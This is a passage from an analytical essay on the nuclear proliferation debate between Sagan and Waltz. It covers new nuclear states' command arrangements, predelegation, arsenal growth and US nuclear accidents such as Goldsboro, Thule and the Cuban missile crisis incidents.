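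It is less clear how much of this a nuclear force could copy. Carrier crews launch and land aircraft all day and see their mistakes at once. Missile crews can practise handling warheads and following launch procedures, but nobody can learn to fight a nuclear war by trial and error. A sailor who wrongly stops flight operations only delays some landings, but a missile crew that stops during a real attack has failed at the "always" half of the always/never dilemma, so its commanders will not want to make stopping easy. The carrier rule would work much better in peacetime maintenance, where nothing is urgent.

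The Berkeley researchers also chose organizations that already seemed to be succeeding, which makes it hard to tell which of the organizations' habits mattered. Rochlin and colleagues got one useful comparison when the navy cut two weeks from a carrier's preparation to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This kind of reliability takes steady spending on practice, which a poor state under threat may be tempted to cut.

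Engineers have criticized both schools. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argued that the findings of high reliability research have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. But Leveson is more confident than Perrow that better engineering and management can prevent accidents in these systems. Her position seems the most reasonable on the general question. There is good reason to expect hidden faults, as Perrow and Sagan argue, but also to think that some organizations, such as the aircraft carriers, find more of their faults than others do.

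Competition might push businesses to improve, because careless firms lose money and close. Waltz had made a similar argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), writing that states need not be rational, because others copy the successful ones and the rest "fall by the wayside". Sagan replied that in this case, a state that falls by the wayside has used its nuclear weapons. Other states might well learn from it, but only after the disaster the theory was supposed to rule out.

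### Why new nuclear states might do worse

So far, Sagan's argument applies to both old and new nuclear states. Waltz had asked why new ones should have more difficulty than old ones, and Sagan gives five reasons.

Sagan argues that some new nuclear states lack the money and skill to build safe weapons, so their weapons will be cruder and stay crude for longer. His main example is Iraq's design. The more uranium a bomb's core contains, the less squeezing it needs to start a chain reaction. According to United Nations inspectors he quotes, the Iraqi design packed in so much that the bomb would always have been on the verge of going off. One inspector thought a rifle bullet might be enough to trigger it. If so, Iraq had given up much of the margin that protects a bomb in a fire or a crash. The evidence is thin, since it comes from unnamed inspectors and concerns a bomb that Iraq never finished,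 but it shows that a determined and well-funded program could produce a very dangerous design.

Secrecy makes this worse. In an opaque program, few people know enough to check the safety work, and no journalist or legislator asks about it. Engineers also can't carry out the full-scale nuclear tests that would help them develop safe designs. Sagan cites South Africa, whose engineers judged that their first, untested device could not meet the safety, security and reliability standards they were then drawing up. An optimist could also cite this case, because the South Africans found the weakness themselves, in a secret program and without a nuclear explosion. They were also writing stricter standards, as Waltz expected trained people to do.

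Because the superpowers were far apart, they began with more time to check a warning of attack than newer rivals have. Early in the Cold War, both sides relied on bombers and had hours. Long-range missiles cut this to about thirty minutes in the 1960s, and missile submarines patrolling off their coasts cut it to less than ten in the 1970s, but by then both sides had decades of experience. India and Pakistan share a border, so they had only minutes from the start. Sagan also expects poorer states to have less reliable warning systems.

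Fear of a sudden attack on the capital may also push leaders toward predelegation. Optimists doubt this, because a ruler who fears a coup will not want to hand nuclear weapons to his generals. Sagan answers that Saddam Hussein feared coups and still gave officers advance authority to use chemical and biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War.

The remaining reason is domestic unrest. Waltz had asked whom a faction in a civil war would aim at, and Sagan replies that unrest is dangerous even if nobody aims a weapon. Rival units might fight over a base and hit a warhead, or unpaid technicians might sabotage the equipment. In 1992, a programmer at the Ignalina nuclear power station in Lithuania reported a virus in the safety computer, and investigators concluded that he had planted it himself to earn a bonus. Unrest can also lead officials to take risks deliberately. In October 1966, during the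 Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across China. He knew the danger, but he wanted a public success to protect the weapons program from radicals.

Only the point about warning times comes directly from Perrow, because it concerns tight coupling. A reader who rejects normal accident theory could still worry about bad designs and civil wars. Some of the reasons also apply to fewer states than they once did, since Israel is now the only nuclear state that has never acknowledged its weapons. Short warning times remain a problem for India and Pakistan because the distance between them is fixed.

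In the 1990s Sagan saw the danger mainly in military organizations and recommended civilian control with checks and balances. His later work pays more attention to the rulers themselves. It includes a 2018 article, "Armed and Dangerous: When Dictators Get the Bomb", and *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), a book on deterrence in the new nuclear age that he edited with Vipin Narang. A dictator may control his generals completely and face no checks himself. Sagan's argument about blame should apply especially there, because few subordinates would dare to tell a dictator that his bomb might explode if dropped.

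### Was the United States a tough test?

Sagan's most detailed evidence of accidents comes from the United States. He infers from this "tough test" that failures would be worse in the new nuclear states. That would follow if organizational quality were the only difference between them and the United States.

The United States also had far more weapons to lose control of, and it kept many of them on airborne bombers or on missiles ready for prompt launch. Waltz put the number of American strategic warheads at ten thousand. A new state with fifty would need an accident rate per warhead two hundred times as high to have as many accidents in a year. Sagan gives reasons to expect a higher rate but does not estimate how much higher, and nothing in his evidence suggests a difference of that size. For crashes, fires and mishandled bombs, the United States was a tough test of how well an organization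 could perform, but the size and readiness of its arsenal also made accidents easy to find.

The risk of false warning, by contrast, depends little on how many warheads a state owns. A faulty radar and a frightened president are enough to cause a mistaken launch, whether the state has fifty warheads or ten thousand. Sagan's inference is therefore much stronger for false warning, particularly for neighbours with poor radars. Its strength is intermediate for unauthorized use, because the danger grows with the number of people who have custody of complete weapons but also depends on how reliable they are and what authority they hold.

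Normal accident theory points to a similar limit. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry, that the theory applies to systems that are complex and tightly coupled, which ten bombs stored in pieces in a vault are not. Sagan words his claim carefully, doubting whether any state can build a *large* nuclear arsenal that is completely safe from accident. To extend the American evidence to new nuclear states, he has to expect their forces to become more like the American one.

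The records are also hard to compare. Sagan put the American evidence first partly because there is more of it. The United States has released documents and let researchers interview its officers, while most new nuclear states have published very little. A shorter list of known accidents in Pakistan or Israel may mean that fewer happened, or only that fewer were disclosed.

### The lull before the storm

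Sagan acknowledges that the new nuclear states have had no catastrophic accidents, but he attributes this to the state of their weapons. In *More Will Be Worse*, he argues that a government's safety problems will stay largely dormant as long as it does not deploy fully assembled weapons and launchers, but are likely to emerge quickly once it does. Because he expects new nuclear forces to change, he calls the good record so far "only the lull before the storm".

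This makes his theory easier to test than a general warning that something will go wrong someday, because researchers know when to start looking for problems. The theory also allows for a long period without problems, which would not prove that the weapons are safe. But Sagan says only that the probability will be high "over time", without giving a rate or a deadline, and he does not say how serious a problem must be to count. If a state deploys its weapons and has several near misses but no explosion in thirty years, Sagan could cite the near misses as support for his view, and Waltz could cite the absence of an explosion.

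Optimists can accept the prediction and still expect the lull to last if new nuclear states keep to the small, disassembled forces that Seng had in mind. But officers usually want more weapons, and those who plan to strike first will want them ready. The search for survivable forces, which Waltz recommended, adds to this pressure. A submarine is very hard to find and destroy, but to deter anyone while on patrol, it has to carry its warheads.

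## Whether small, simple arsenals make up for weaker organizations

Seng and Sagan agree that a safe arsenal is a small one, with warheads stored apart from missiles. They disagree about whether a government would keep its weapons like that once it expected an attack.

### Control in a crisis

Peter Feaver, who answered Seng in *Neooptimists and the Enduring Problem of Nuclear Proliferation* (1997), had addressed this problem before Seng's article appeared, in *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992/93). With little reliable data on new nuclear states, he reasoned from general principles about what would shape their command systems. According to Arceneaux's dissertation on how such states control their weapons, *Beyond the Rubicon* (2019), the factors Feaver and Sagan used include foreign threats to a state and relations between its civilian leaders and armed forces.

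Fear of a sudden strike favours delegating control of nuclear weapons, while distrust of officers favours keeping it centralized. A new nuclear state may well have both problems, with a stronger neighbour and a history of coups.

The fear of attack complicates Seng's argument. A small force that is easy to control in peacetime may also be easy to destroy. Leaders who know this may want to assemble the weapons and move them out of their depots as a crisis deepens. If they doubt that their orders will get through, they may also want officers to be able to fire without orders. They would then have less control over the weapons when they most need it.

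Suppose a state that keeps its weapons in storage runs a one-in-10,000 risk of accidental use each year. Once a decade, it hands the weapons out during a two-week crisis, and the risk over those two weeks is one in 100. Over ten years, the crisis adds about ten times as much risk as all the peacetime combined. These figures are invented, but if the real ones are similar, Seng's point about having few custodians to watch addresses only a small part of the danger.

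An optimist would reply that the leaders have no need to panic because, as Knopf describes the optimists' view, an attacker will not dare to strike unless it is completely certain of destroying every weapon. But the decision to delegate depends on the owner's doubts about whether its weapons would survive. If each weapon in the state with ten has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed in an attack, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one survives and hits one of the attacker's cities. That risk is likely to deter the attacker, but the remaining 35 per cent chance of losing every weapon can still frighten the owner into handing them out.

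### What Saddam Hussein did in 1990–91

In Iraq, Saddam Hussein feared coups but still predelegated authority to use weapons, although these were chemical and biological, not nuclear. Sagan recounts that before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam gave senior officers of his Special Security Organization advance authority over 25 Scud missiles armed with botulinum toxin, anthrax and aflatoxin, and over fifty chemical warheads. They were to fire at Israel if they believed that Israel or the American-led coalition had attacked Baghdad with nuclear weapons. They might have concluded this from what they could see or from losing all communication with Baghdad.

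Saddam had already described such a policy to American senators in April 1990. He told them that he and his commanders might be meeting in Baghdad when an atomic bomb fell on them. He said air and missile commanders therefore had instructions to target Israel with every weapon that could reach it if a city was hit and no order came from above. He had reason to tell the senators this even if it was untrue, since the threat could work only if his enemies heard about it.

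Two incidents during the war show how such an order could go wrong. On 28 January 1991, American aircraft bombed a large ammunition bunker outside Basra. The explosion was so big that the Soviet Union and Israel saw it in satellite data and asked Washington about it. On another occasion, someone who had seen a large explosion announced over an open radio channel that "the blokes have just nuked Kuwait". An Iraqi officer in charge of a Scud battery, whose telephone was dead, could not have checked with Washington as the Soviet and Israeli governments did.

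No Iraqi officer fired a chemical or biological missile, although coalition aircraft bombed Baghdad and its communications for weeks. This gives optimists some support, but we don't know how often the officers lost contact with the capital, so we can't tell how severely the war tested them. Saddam gave the authority to fire to officers of the Special Security Organization, which existed to protect his regime, rather than relying on the regular army. His fear of a coup seems to have affected whom he chose without stopping him from delegating. Choosing loyal officers reduces the risk of rebellion, but they can still mistake a burning ammunition dump for a nuclear attack.

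Saddam's case shows that a ruler's fear of coups is not enough to rule out predelegation. It doesn't prove that new nuclear states will predelegate, because a ruler with six nuclear bombs might be less willing to part with them than Saddam was with his chemical warheads.

### Whether a small force can stay hidden

Seng's argument depends heavily on hiding the weapons, which is harder than their small size suggests. Soldiers and engineers have to build the shelters, guard them and talk to one another, and they tend to do these things the same way each time.

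In one of Sagan's Cold War examples, the Soviet military put triple fences around the buildings that housed its supposedly secret missile silos, and built the access roads with wide curves so that long vehicles could get round them. American analysts learned to look for these features in photographs. The fences helped protect the warheads from thieves and saboteurs, but also made them easier for an enemy to find. A poor state that guards its depots well could reveal their locations in the same way.

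Poor security can also reveal where missile submarines are. In the early 1970s, the Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk because it considered those waters safe from spies. It had also put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor near the cable. An American submarine crew found and tapped the cable, and the US Navy learned where Soviet missile submarines in the Pacific would patrol. The Soviet General Staff kept using the cable until an American spy told Moscow about the operation.

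North Korea, though extremely secretive, made a similar mistake in the early 1990s, when it apparently tried to hide nuclear waste at its Yongbyon reactor site. Soviet specialists had trained its staff, who copied Soviet waste stores so closely that American intelligence agencies recognised the layout.

Most of these examples involve silos, cables and buildings, which stay in one place. Lorry-mounted missiles that move every night are harder to find, and an attacker would need to find nearly all of them at once. Sagan's evidence therefore does not show that hiding will fail, but it gives cautious leaders good reason to worry, which makes them more likely to delegate the authority to launch.

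China is the hardest case for the view that a vulnerable state will loosen control of its nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, the officers in charge of its missiles kept asking for more missiles but did not press for better protection of the ones they had. China did not develop effective camouflage or start basing missiles in caves until 1975, after Mao approved a report from a weapons institute. Despite the risk of attack, China seems to have kept its missile crews under very tight control.

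### When crews get the ability to fire

Every state must hand its weapons to crews before it can use them, so Vipin Narang, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorts states by when they do this. In the Nautilus Institute paper on regional powers, he also distinguishes the ability to fire from the authority to fire. A submarine crew, for example, may be able to launch but be under strict orders to wait.

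Narang thinks the timing depends mainly on what a state wants its weapons for.

| When crews get the ability to fire | Narang's examples | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| In peacetime | United States, United Kingdom | Complacency, and small risks that add up over the years |
| Early in a crisis | Pakistan, North Korea, perhaps India | Inexperienced crews with poor links to the capital |
| In the middle of a war | South Africa, Israel in the 1970s | Acting too late to bring in an ally |
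| Late in a war | China | Orders that never reach the missiles |

South Africa comes closest to the arsenal Seng had in mind. It built six bombs that worked by firing one piece of uranium into another, and kept the two halves of each in separate vaults. Political, military and scientific representatives all had to take part in assembling a weapon. The government had little reason to rush, because it did not plan to use the bombs on a battlefield. If it was losing a war, it meant to let Western governments inspect a bomb, or to test one, to get the United States to intervene. At most, it might have had to trust one bomber pilot with a complete weapon.

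Israel had a similar plan for much of the Cold War. During the 1973 war, according to Narang, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan ordered some nuclear forces moved so that the Americans would notice. Narang doubts that Israel gave anyone in the field the ability to fire. For states like these, the risk of unauthorized use probably stays low even in wartime, because the weapons are meant mainly to get an ally's attention.

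China's land-based missiles also fit Seng's description, at least as Narang found them in 2019. China stored the warheads in a central depot that served several smaller sites, and the head of the Central Military Commission had to approve each step towards readiness. Missile units even practised attaching and releasing warheads on the assumption that nuclear weapons had already hit China. But this restraint is expensive because it requires communications that will still work after a nuclear attack, and Narang thinks this takes about as much investment as the American system does. Although storing warheads in a depot is simple, a poor state may not be able to afford the more complex system needed to retrieve and launch them during a nuclear war.

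India began with a similar arrangement. The civilian atomic energy agency held the nuclear cores, defence scientists held the other parts of the warheads, and the armed forces held the missiles. An officer who wanted to fire without orders would have needed help from two other organizations. Some of India's newer missiles travel in sealed canisters, which protect them, shorten the time to launch, and let crews move them with warheads already attached. India may still keep warheads off these missiles in peacetime, but taking a missile out of its canister to remove the warhead would give up much of the canister's benefit.

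India has also sent missile submarines to sea, and its government announced the first deterrent patrol in November 2018. Narang suggests that India could keep central (assertive) control of its land-based missiles until the very end of a crisis while using delegative control at sea, where submarine crews would have the ability to fire from the day they leave port.

### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan wants its nuclear weapons to stop India's stronger army. It built a short-range missile, the Nasr, to use against Indian troops who had crossed the border. In peacetime, according to Narang, Pakistan keeps these missiles in garrisons, separate from their warheads and under firm central control. If India mobilised, Pakistan would probably attach the warheads and prepare to send the batteries towards the front. After that, little might prevent a crew from firing, even if the rules still required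 an order from the National Command Authority.

Pakistan would give up this control because India might cut the crews off. B. S. Nagal, a retired head of India's nuclear forces, has suggested that India would try to disrupt Pakistan's communications. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, has suggested that Pakistan must keep at least its short-range missiles usable if contact fails. Narang concludes that Pakistan could end up with ten red lines, one for each brigadier who commands a battery and has to decide alone whether the Indian advance threatens the state's survival.

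Suppose that each of ten isolated commanders has a 2 per cent chance of firing when the government would not have wanted it. If they decide independently, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one of them fires. In practice, they would all be reacting to the same war, so they might all hold back or several might fire at once. Either way, control of even a small arsenal would rest with ten frightened officers instead of one frightened president, and few of the officers will have practised for the situation.

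Arceneaux, whose *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* develops his dissertation's argument, describes a form of unauthorized use that fits these batteries well. A commander may fire without asking because the enemy is about to overrun his position or capture his weapons, and he may think his government would want him to. He will have to decide sooner if his missiles are close to the front.

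The Pakistani government may accept this danger partly because it helps deter India. Indian generals have one more reason not to cross the border if they doubt that Islamabad could restrain its own brigadiers. This supports Waltz's view that nuclear weapons make invasion unattractive, but the added deterrence comes from a greater risk of accidental use if India invades anyway.

Narang expected North Korea to go further. Kim Jong Un has indicated that he alone controls the weapons, and the state once published a picture of a red button on his desk. But the American military might kill him or cut his communications in the first hours of a war. Narang mentions rumours that North Korea once relied on its mobile phone network to control its nuclear forces. He wrote in 2019 that it would not be irrational for Kim to delegate launch authority very early, or to arrange for retaliation that would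 go ahead without him.

In September 2022, North Korea adopted a law that does something like this on paper. It gives Kim sole command of the nuclear forces and provides for a nuclear strike, following a plan decided in advance, "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers their command system. The law doesn't specify who would judge that the system was in danger, or how the order would reach the missile units.

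Like Saddam's remarks to the senators, the law is partly meant to warn enemies that killing the leader would not save them. Kim may have made no practical arrangements to carry it out. If he has made them, the clearest danger is a false warning. Someone would have to decide whether a command post had gone silent because of an attack or a power failure, and the law calls for an immediate response. North Korea may still be one of the most dangerous nuclear states in a crisis, even if it keeps its warheads in storage in peacetime.

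### Why states choose different systems

We cannot predict from Feaver's two pressures what a state will do when it faces both. Arceneaux tried to fill this gap by sorting command systems into three patterns. States with delegative systems hand over the ability to fire in peacetime, those with conditional systems do so early in a crisis, and those with assertive systems do so only late in a crisis. He explains a state's choice by a combination of three factors: whether it has a nearby enemy with stronger conventional forces, how serious the domestic threats to its government are, and how much independence its military has.

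Arceneaux interviewed political and military officials in India and Pakistan to find out how their systems developed. He argues that earlier theories relied too heavily on the Cold War, when the superpowers had vast resources and little reason to fear coups. This criticism gives some support to Karl's similar complaint about the pessimists. But the conditional pattern also supports the pessimists' worry about crises, because it describes a state that looks assertive until a crisis, when assertive control matters most.

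Arceneaux's three causes do not include the size of the arsenal, and Narang gives more weight to a state's strategy. Size may still have an indirect effect, because a handful of weapons is easier to destroy and a frightened owner may release them sooner. Neither writer treats a small arsenal as a guarantee of central control. South Africa and Pakistan both began with few weapons, but South Africa could leave its bombs disassembled because, unlike Pakistan, it was not counting on them to stop an army at the border. Seng was right that a small force can stay in storage, but whether it does depends a good deal on geography and politics, which a government cannot easily change.

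### How long arsenals stay small

Waltz imagined a new nuclear state with ten weapons and ten dummies. Most of the states in this dispute now have well over ten weapons. SIPRI's yearly estimates, which include stored warheads, show how the arsenals grew over one decade.

| State | Warheads, January 2015 | Warheads, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 260 | 600 |
| India | 90–110 | 180 |
| Pakistan | 100–120 | 170 |
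| Israel | 80 | 90 |
| North Korea | 6–8 | 50 |

These figures are approximate, especially for Israel and North Korea. Israel's arsenal barely changed, so growth is not inevitable. But China's more than doubled, and North Korea's grew from roughly the size Waltz had in mind to about fifty warheads.

Much of the advantage Seng sees in having fewer custodians remains despite this growth. If each warhead has twenty custodians, and one in every 100,000 custodians tries to misuse a weapon each year, Pakistan's 170 warheads would lead to an attempt about once every 29 years. That is much more often than with ten warheads, but far less often than with the ten thousand in the American strategic arsenal of 1981.

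A state can lose the protection that storage provides without building any new warheads. Suppose a government with 180 warheads puts a dozen on a submarine and keeps the rest in a vault. Its arsenal is no bigger, but a crew that may be out of contact for days now has a dozen complete weapons, and one is enough for an accident. China kept almost all of its warheads in storage for decades, but SIPRI estimated in 2025 that about 24 of them, a small part of its arsenal, were on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

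## Whether the first years were the most dangerous for the older nuclear states

Waltz thought the dangers of a new nuclear force were temporary. If he was right, the older nuclear states should have had accidents most often in their first years and less often as they gained experience. Only the United States has published enough to check this in any detail.

### The American accident list

In September 1980, a repairman in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket, which bounced and punctured a fuel tank on a Titan II missile. About eight and a half hours later, the fuel vapour exploded, fatally injuring a member of the team sent to deal with the leak. The warhead remained intact. According to the National Security Archive's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013), the accident led the Pentagon to prepare its list of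 nuclear weapon accidents.

The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* describes 32 accidents. Its definition of an accident covers the burning or explosion of a weapon or its parts, radioactive contamination, the loss or theft of a weapon, and any launch that could risk war. None of the 32 caused even a partial nuclear explosion. The table groups them by period and lists them alongside the size of the American stockpile, using totals the government later declassified. A warhead-year is one warhead held for one year.

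| Period | Accidents | Warheads at end of period | Warhead-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–55 | 5 | about 2,400 | about 1,400 |
| 1956–65 | 23 | about 31,000 | about 8,000 |
| 1966–80 | 4 | about 24,000 | about 100,000 |

The number of accidents peaked in the second decade after the first American nuclear test in July 1945, and 27 of the 32 happened more than ten years after the test. This is evidence against the idea that a state's first years are the most dangerous.

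But the accident rate per warhead was highest in the early years. It fell almost sixfold after 1955 and more than twelvefold after 1965. So the United States got better at looking after its weapons, but it acquired them so quickly that the total number of accidents still rose. A new nuclear state with fifty warheads and the American per-warhead accident rate of the early 1950s would have a serious accident about once every 28 years, while the United States averaged more than two a year from 1956 to 1965.

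The early accident rate is unreliable because it is based on five accidents, all in 1950. The next one on the list is from March 1956. The Pentagon's researchers thought it possible, though unlikely, that an early accident had gone unreported.

The five accidents of 1950 were also less dangerous than they sound, because none of the bombs had a live capsule of nuclear material inside. Crews kept the capsule separate from the bomb during most operations. In August 1950, a B-29 bomber crashed on take-off in California and burned for 12 to 15 minutes before the bomb's conventional explosive went off. The crash and the explosion killed nineteen people, but a nuclear explosion was impossible because there was no capsule on board.

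The list has gaps. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, trace the official count from 17 accidents in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and then 32. They point out that it still omits four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) called the Pentagon's accounts "incomplete, uneven, and vague". Smaller mishaps were far more common. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968.

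A larger limitation is that the list mostly covers damage to weapons and includes little about unauthorized use or false warning. It has no entry for 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis.

### Goldsboro, 1961

In the late 1950s, American designers began building the nuclear material permanently into the bomb. These sealed-pit weapons were ready for immediate use, which suited the Strategic Air Command's plans to keep armed bombers on alert, but crews could no longer make a bomb safe by leaving the nuclear material out. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reproduces papers from 1958 in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor". The Chiefs relied on safety controls and on the four separate mechanisms needed to set off a weapon.

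On 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert was carrying two sealed-pit hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, near Goldsboro, North Carolina, when its right wing failed. In a deliberate attack, cords called lanyards would have pulled out the bombs' safing pins, allowing a generator in each bomb to supply power. As the aircraft broke up, the forces on it pulled the lanyards and removed the pins.

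One bomb then behaved much as it would have in an attack. Its parachute opened, its timer ran and its high-voltage battery came on. It landed almost undamaged but did not explode, because its arm/safe switch had been set to "safe" before it fell.

The other bomb's parachute did not open, so the timer did not start the battery, and the bomb broke apart when it hit the ground. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but damaged the electrical contacts the switch needed to work. The Air Force dug fifty feet down in waterlogged farmland but did not find one of the bomb's pieces, which contained uranium. It later bought the right to stop anyone else from digging there.

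Sandia scientist Parker Jones, whose laboratory was responsible for much of the safety engineering, reviewed the accident eight years later. He concluded that one "low-voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe, in a memo quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*. The same kind of switch had failed in other incidents.

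The safeguards were meant to work together, but the breakup of the aircraft alone defeated most of them because it imitated a deliberate drop. This weakens the answer an optimist could give, that the switch worked as intended. A program to remove the lanyards was under way before the crash, and the investigators recommended carrying it out quickly for bombs on airborne alert.

The United States was no longer a new nuclear state by then, having tested its first bomb more than fifteen years earlier, but sealed-pit weapons and routine flights with them were only a few years old. The official summary of the accident, published in 1981, describes what happened to both bombs when they landed but does not mention that either had begun to arm.

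### The flights over Thule

The bomber that circled over the radar base at Thule, Greenland, helped resolve at least one false alarm. On the night of 24 November 1961, the Strategic Air Command's headquarters lost contact with NORAD, the command that watched for attacks on North America, and with all three radar sites for detecting Soviet missiles. The telephone and telegraph lines were supposed to be independent, so the only explanations seemed to be enemy action or a remarkable coincidence. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. Headquarters then reached the B-52 near Thule by radio, and its crew confirmed that nobody had attacked the base. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, all the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

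On 21 January 1968, fire broke out in the B-52 on this duty. The pilot prepared for an emergency landing at Thule, but the fire grew worse and the crew bailed out before they could contact headquarters. Six of the seven men survived. The empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles away. The conventional explosive in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered radioactive material. Cleanup workers spent four months removing contaminated ice, snow and water.

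Those explosions could have set off a nuclear one only if the bombs were not one-point safe. A weapon is one-point safe if its conventional explosive can go off from any single point, as it might in a crash, without producing a nuclear yield. According to the foundation, nobody could guarantee this for the bombs at Thule. A nuclear explosion would have cut the direct radio link to the base, turned the "bomb alarm" sensor there to red, and destroyed the bomber that was supposed to confirm whether the base had been attacked. All three sources would have suggested a Soviet attack.

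Headquarters might still have waited, because tensions were lower in January 1968 than during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and a nuclear war was unlikely to begin with a single explosion in Greenland. But the people deciding would have had little reason to suspect the bomber. The map of alert routes that the president had approved showed no flight near Thule, apparently because the air force had changed the route without telling the White House.

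Sagan's argument about backups is complicated by the 1961 false alarm, which the supposedly independent telephone lines had created and the bomber helped to settle. The same kind of flight could have caused a worse false alarm seven years later. A radio-equipped aircraft without nuclear weapons could have done the job without that danger. Sagan found that even after airborne alert ended, the Strategic Air Command kept plans to fly nuclear-armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

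### October 1962

Three incidents during the Cuban missile crisis show what the accident list leaves out. The first took place at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles when the crisis began. At four in the morning on 26 October, the base launched the tenth, an Atlas missile, over the Pacific on a scheduled test flight. Sagan notes in *The Limits of Safety*, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), that leaders in Washington were closely watching Soviet missiles in Cuba but did not know about this launch.

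In *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Wright (2015) thinks Soviet observers could have mistaken the missile launch for the start of an attack. That was possible if they had learned of both the warheads and the launch. But Moscow had no early-warning satellite in 1962, as Michael Krepon points out in the Arms Control Wonk post, so it had no quick way to see the launch. The episode is better evidence that Washington knew little about its own forces than that the Soviet Union came close to firing.

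At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the new Minuteman missiles were not ready when the crisis began. According to the base's *Missile crisis spurs untested ICBM usage*, the wing had accepted the first ones before the manufacturer finished testing, and nobody was sure they would work. General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, ordered the wing's commander to find a way to launch them anyway. The wing's airmen improvised, and the first missile went on alert on 27 October.

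Safety rules required the crew to keep the launch equipment and codes apart from the missile. The unit had no armed guards free to escort them from separate storage, so it put everything at the silo, where one person could then have launched a nuclear missile. This is the incident in which someone later altered the evidence. Power's order helps explain what the unit did. In terms of the always/never dilemma, the men were hurrying to ensure that the missile would always launch when ordered, and they gave up much of the assurance that it would never launch otherwise.

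Shortly before nine in the morning on 28 October, operators at the radar post in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. An operator had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite happened to rise over the horizon, in the part of the sky where a missile from Cuba would appear. The coincidence confused the operators.

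Neither of the post's two protections against this mistake was in place. The office that normally told the operators which satellites to expect had been given other work because of the crisis, and the other radars that should have been able to check the report were not operating. NORAD learned that the warning was false when no explosion occurred in Tampa. That evening another radar post, a new one in Laredo, Texas, mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD wrongly thought the report came from Moorestown and so gave it too much credit.

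The crisis helped cause all of these events except the test flight, which went ahead despite it. Because of the crisis, the military put unfinished missiles and radars into service and took people off routine checks. Waltz thought that fear of losing control made Kennedy and Khrushchev more careful, and perhaps it did, but the same fear led people lower in the chain of command to take shortcuts.

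The military learned some specific lessons quickly, but not the general one about keeping tests away from working warning systems. After an unannounced missile test from Florida alarmed radar operators at Moorestown on 26 October, new orders required advance notice of such tests to the radar posts. In November 1979, an exercise tape running on a NORAD computer displayed a false large-scale Soviet attack on screens at four command centres. The government built a separate site for running test tapes only after that incident. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* records that Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable, but that human safeguards would contain them.

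### When the safety measures came

Most of the important American safety measures arrived long after the first bomb.

| Measure | Date | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Coded locks (PALs) ordered for weapons in Europe | 1962 | Weapons stationed abroad, some of them for allied forces |
| One-point safety | Idea took hold by 1959; later a requirement | Sealed-pit weapons |
| End of airborne alert | 1968 | Crashes, cost and the arrival of reliable missiles |
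| Numerical limit on the risk of accidental detonation | Late 1960s | The crashes of the 1960s, especially Palomares and Thule |
| Ban on loading one type of nuclear missile on alert bombers in peacetime | 1990 | Pressure from Congress and press reports |

The coded locks were a precaution rather than a response to an accident. According to the National Security Archive (2022), specialists at Sandia worried about what a person with access to a weapon might do with it, especially as allied soldiers began to train with American weapons. Their October 1961 report, written a year before the improvisation at Malmstrom, recommended coded controls and a rule that nobody should be alone with a nuclear weapon.

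Airborne alert lasted for seven years after Goldsboro. The flights continued after a collision over Palomares, Spain, in January 1966, when the conventional explosive in two hydrogen bombs went off and spread plutonium, and they ended only after Thule. The Pentagon's reasons for ending them were the accidents, the expense, and the reduced need for the flights once it had missiles that could survive an attack. It is hard to know whether safety concerns alone would have ended the flights while bombers were still the main means of retaliation.

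After the Palomares and Thule accidents, a review set a new standard that the annual risk of an accidental nuclear detonation should be no more than one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's specialists found that they could not predict when some weapons in the existing stockpile would detonate in severe accidents such as fires. In 1974 the laboratory wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be retired or modified. Its staff also displayed components that they had burned and crushed, which infuriated some defence officials. The Pentagon did not accept the recommendations in principle until 1979.

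William Stevens, the former Sandia official whose history the archive published, describes the same resistance over smaller matters. Engineers proposed a device to keep a missile warhead from arming until it sensed the conditions of a real launch. They called such devices "goofproofers", and air force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. The officers' pride was an obstacle, as Sagan's theory predicts, although the name may have added to their resistance.

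This history counts against both easy optimism and fatalistic pessimism. The incentive to prevent accidents did not lead the government to fix known faults promptly. But Sandia's engineers kept looking for faults, and over several decades they got many of them fixed. They had a well-funded laboratory, some independence from the armed forces and, eventually, help from Congress, and a new nuclear state may have none of these.

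### The other early nuclear states

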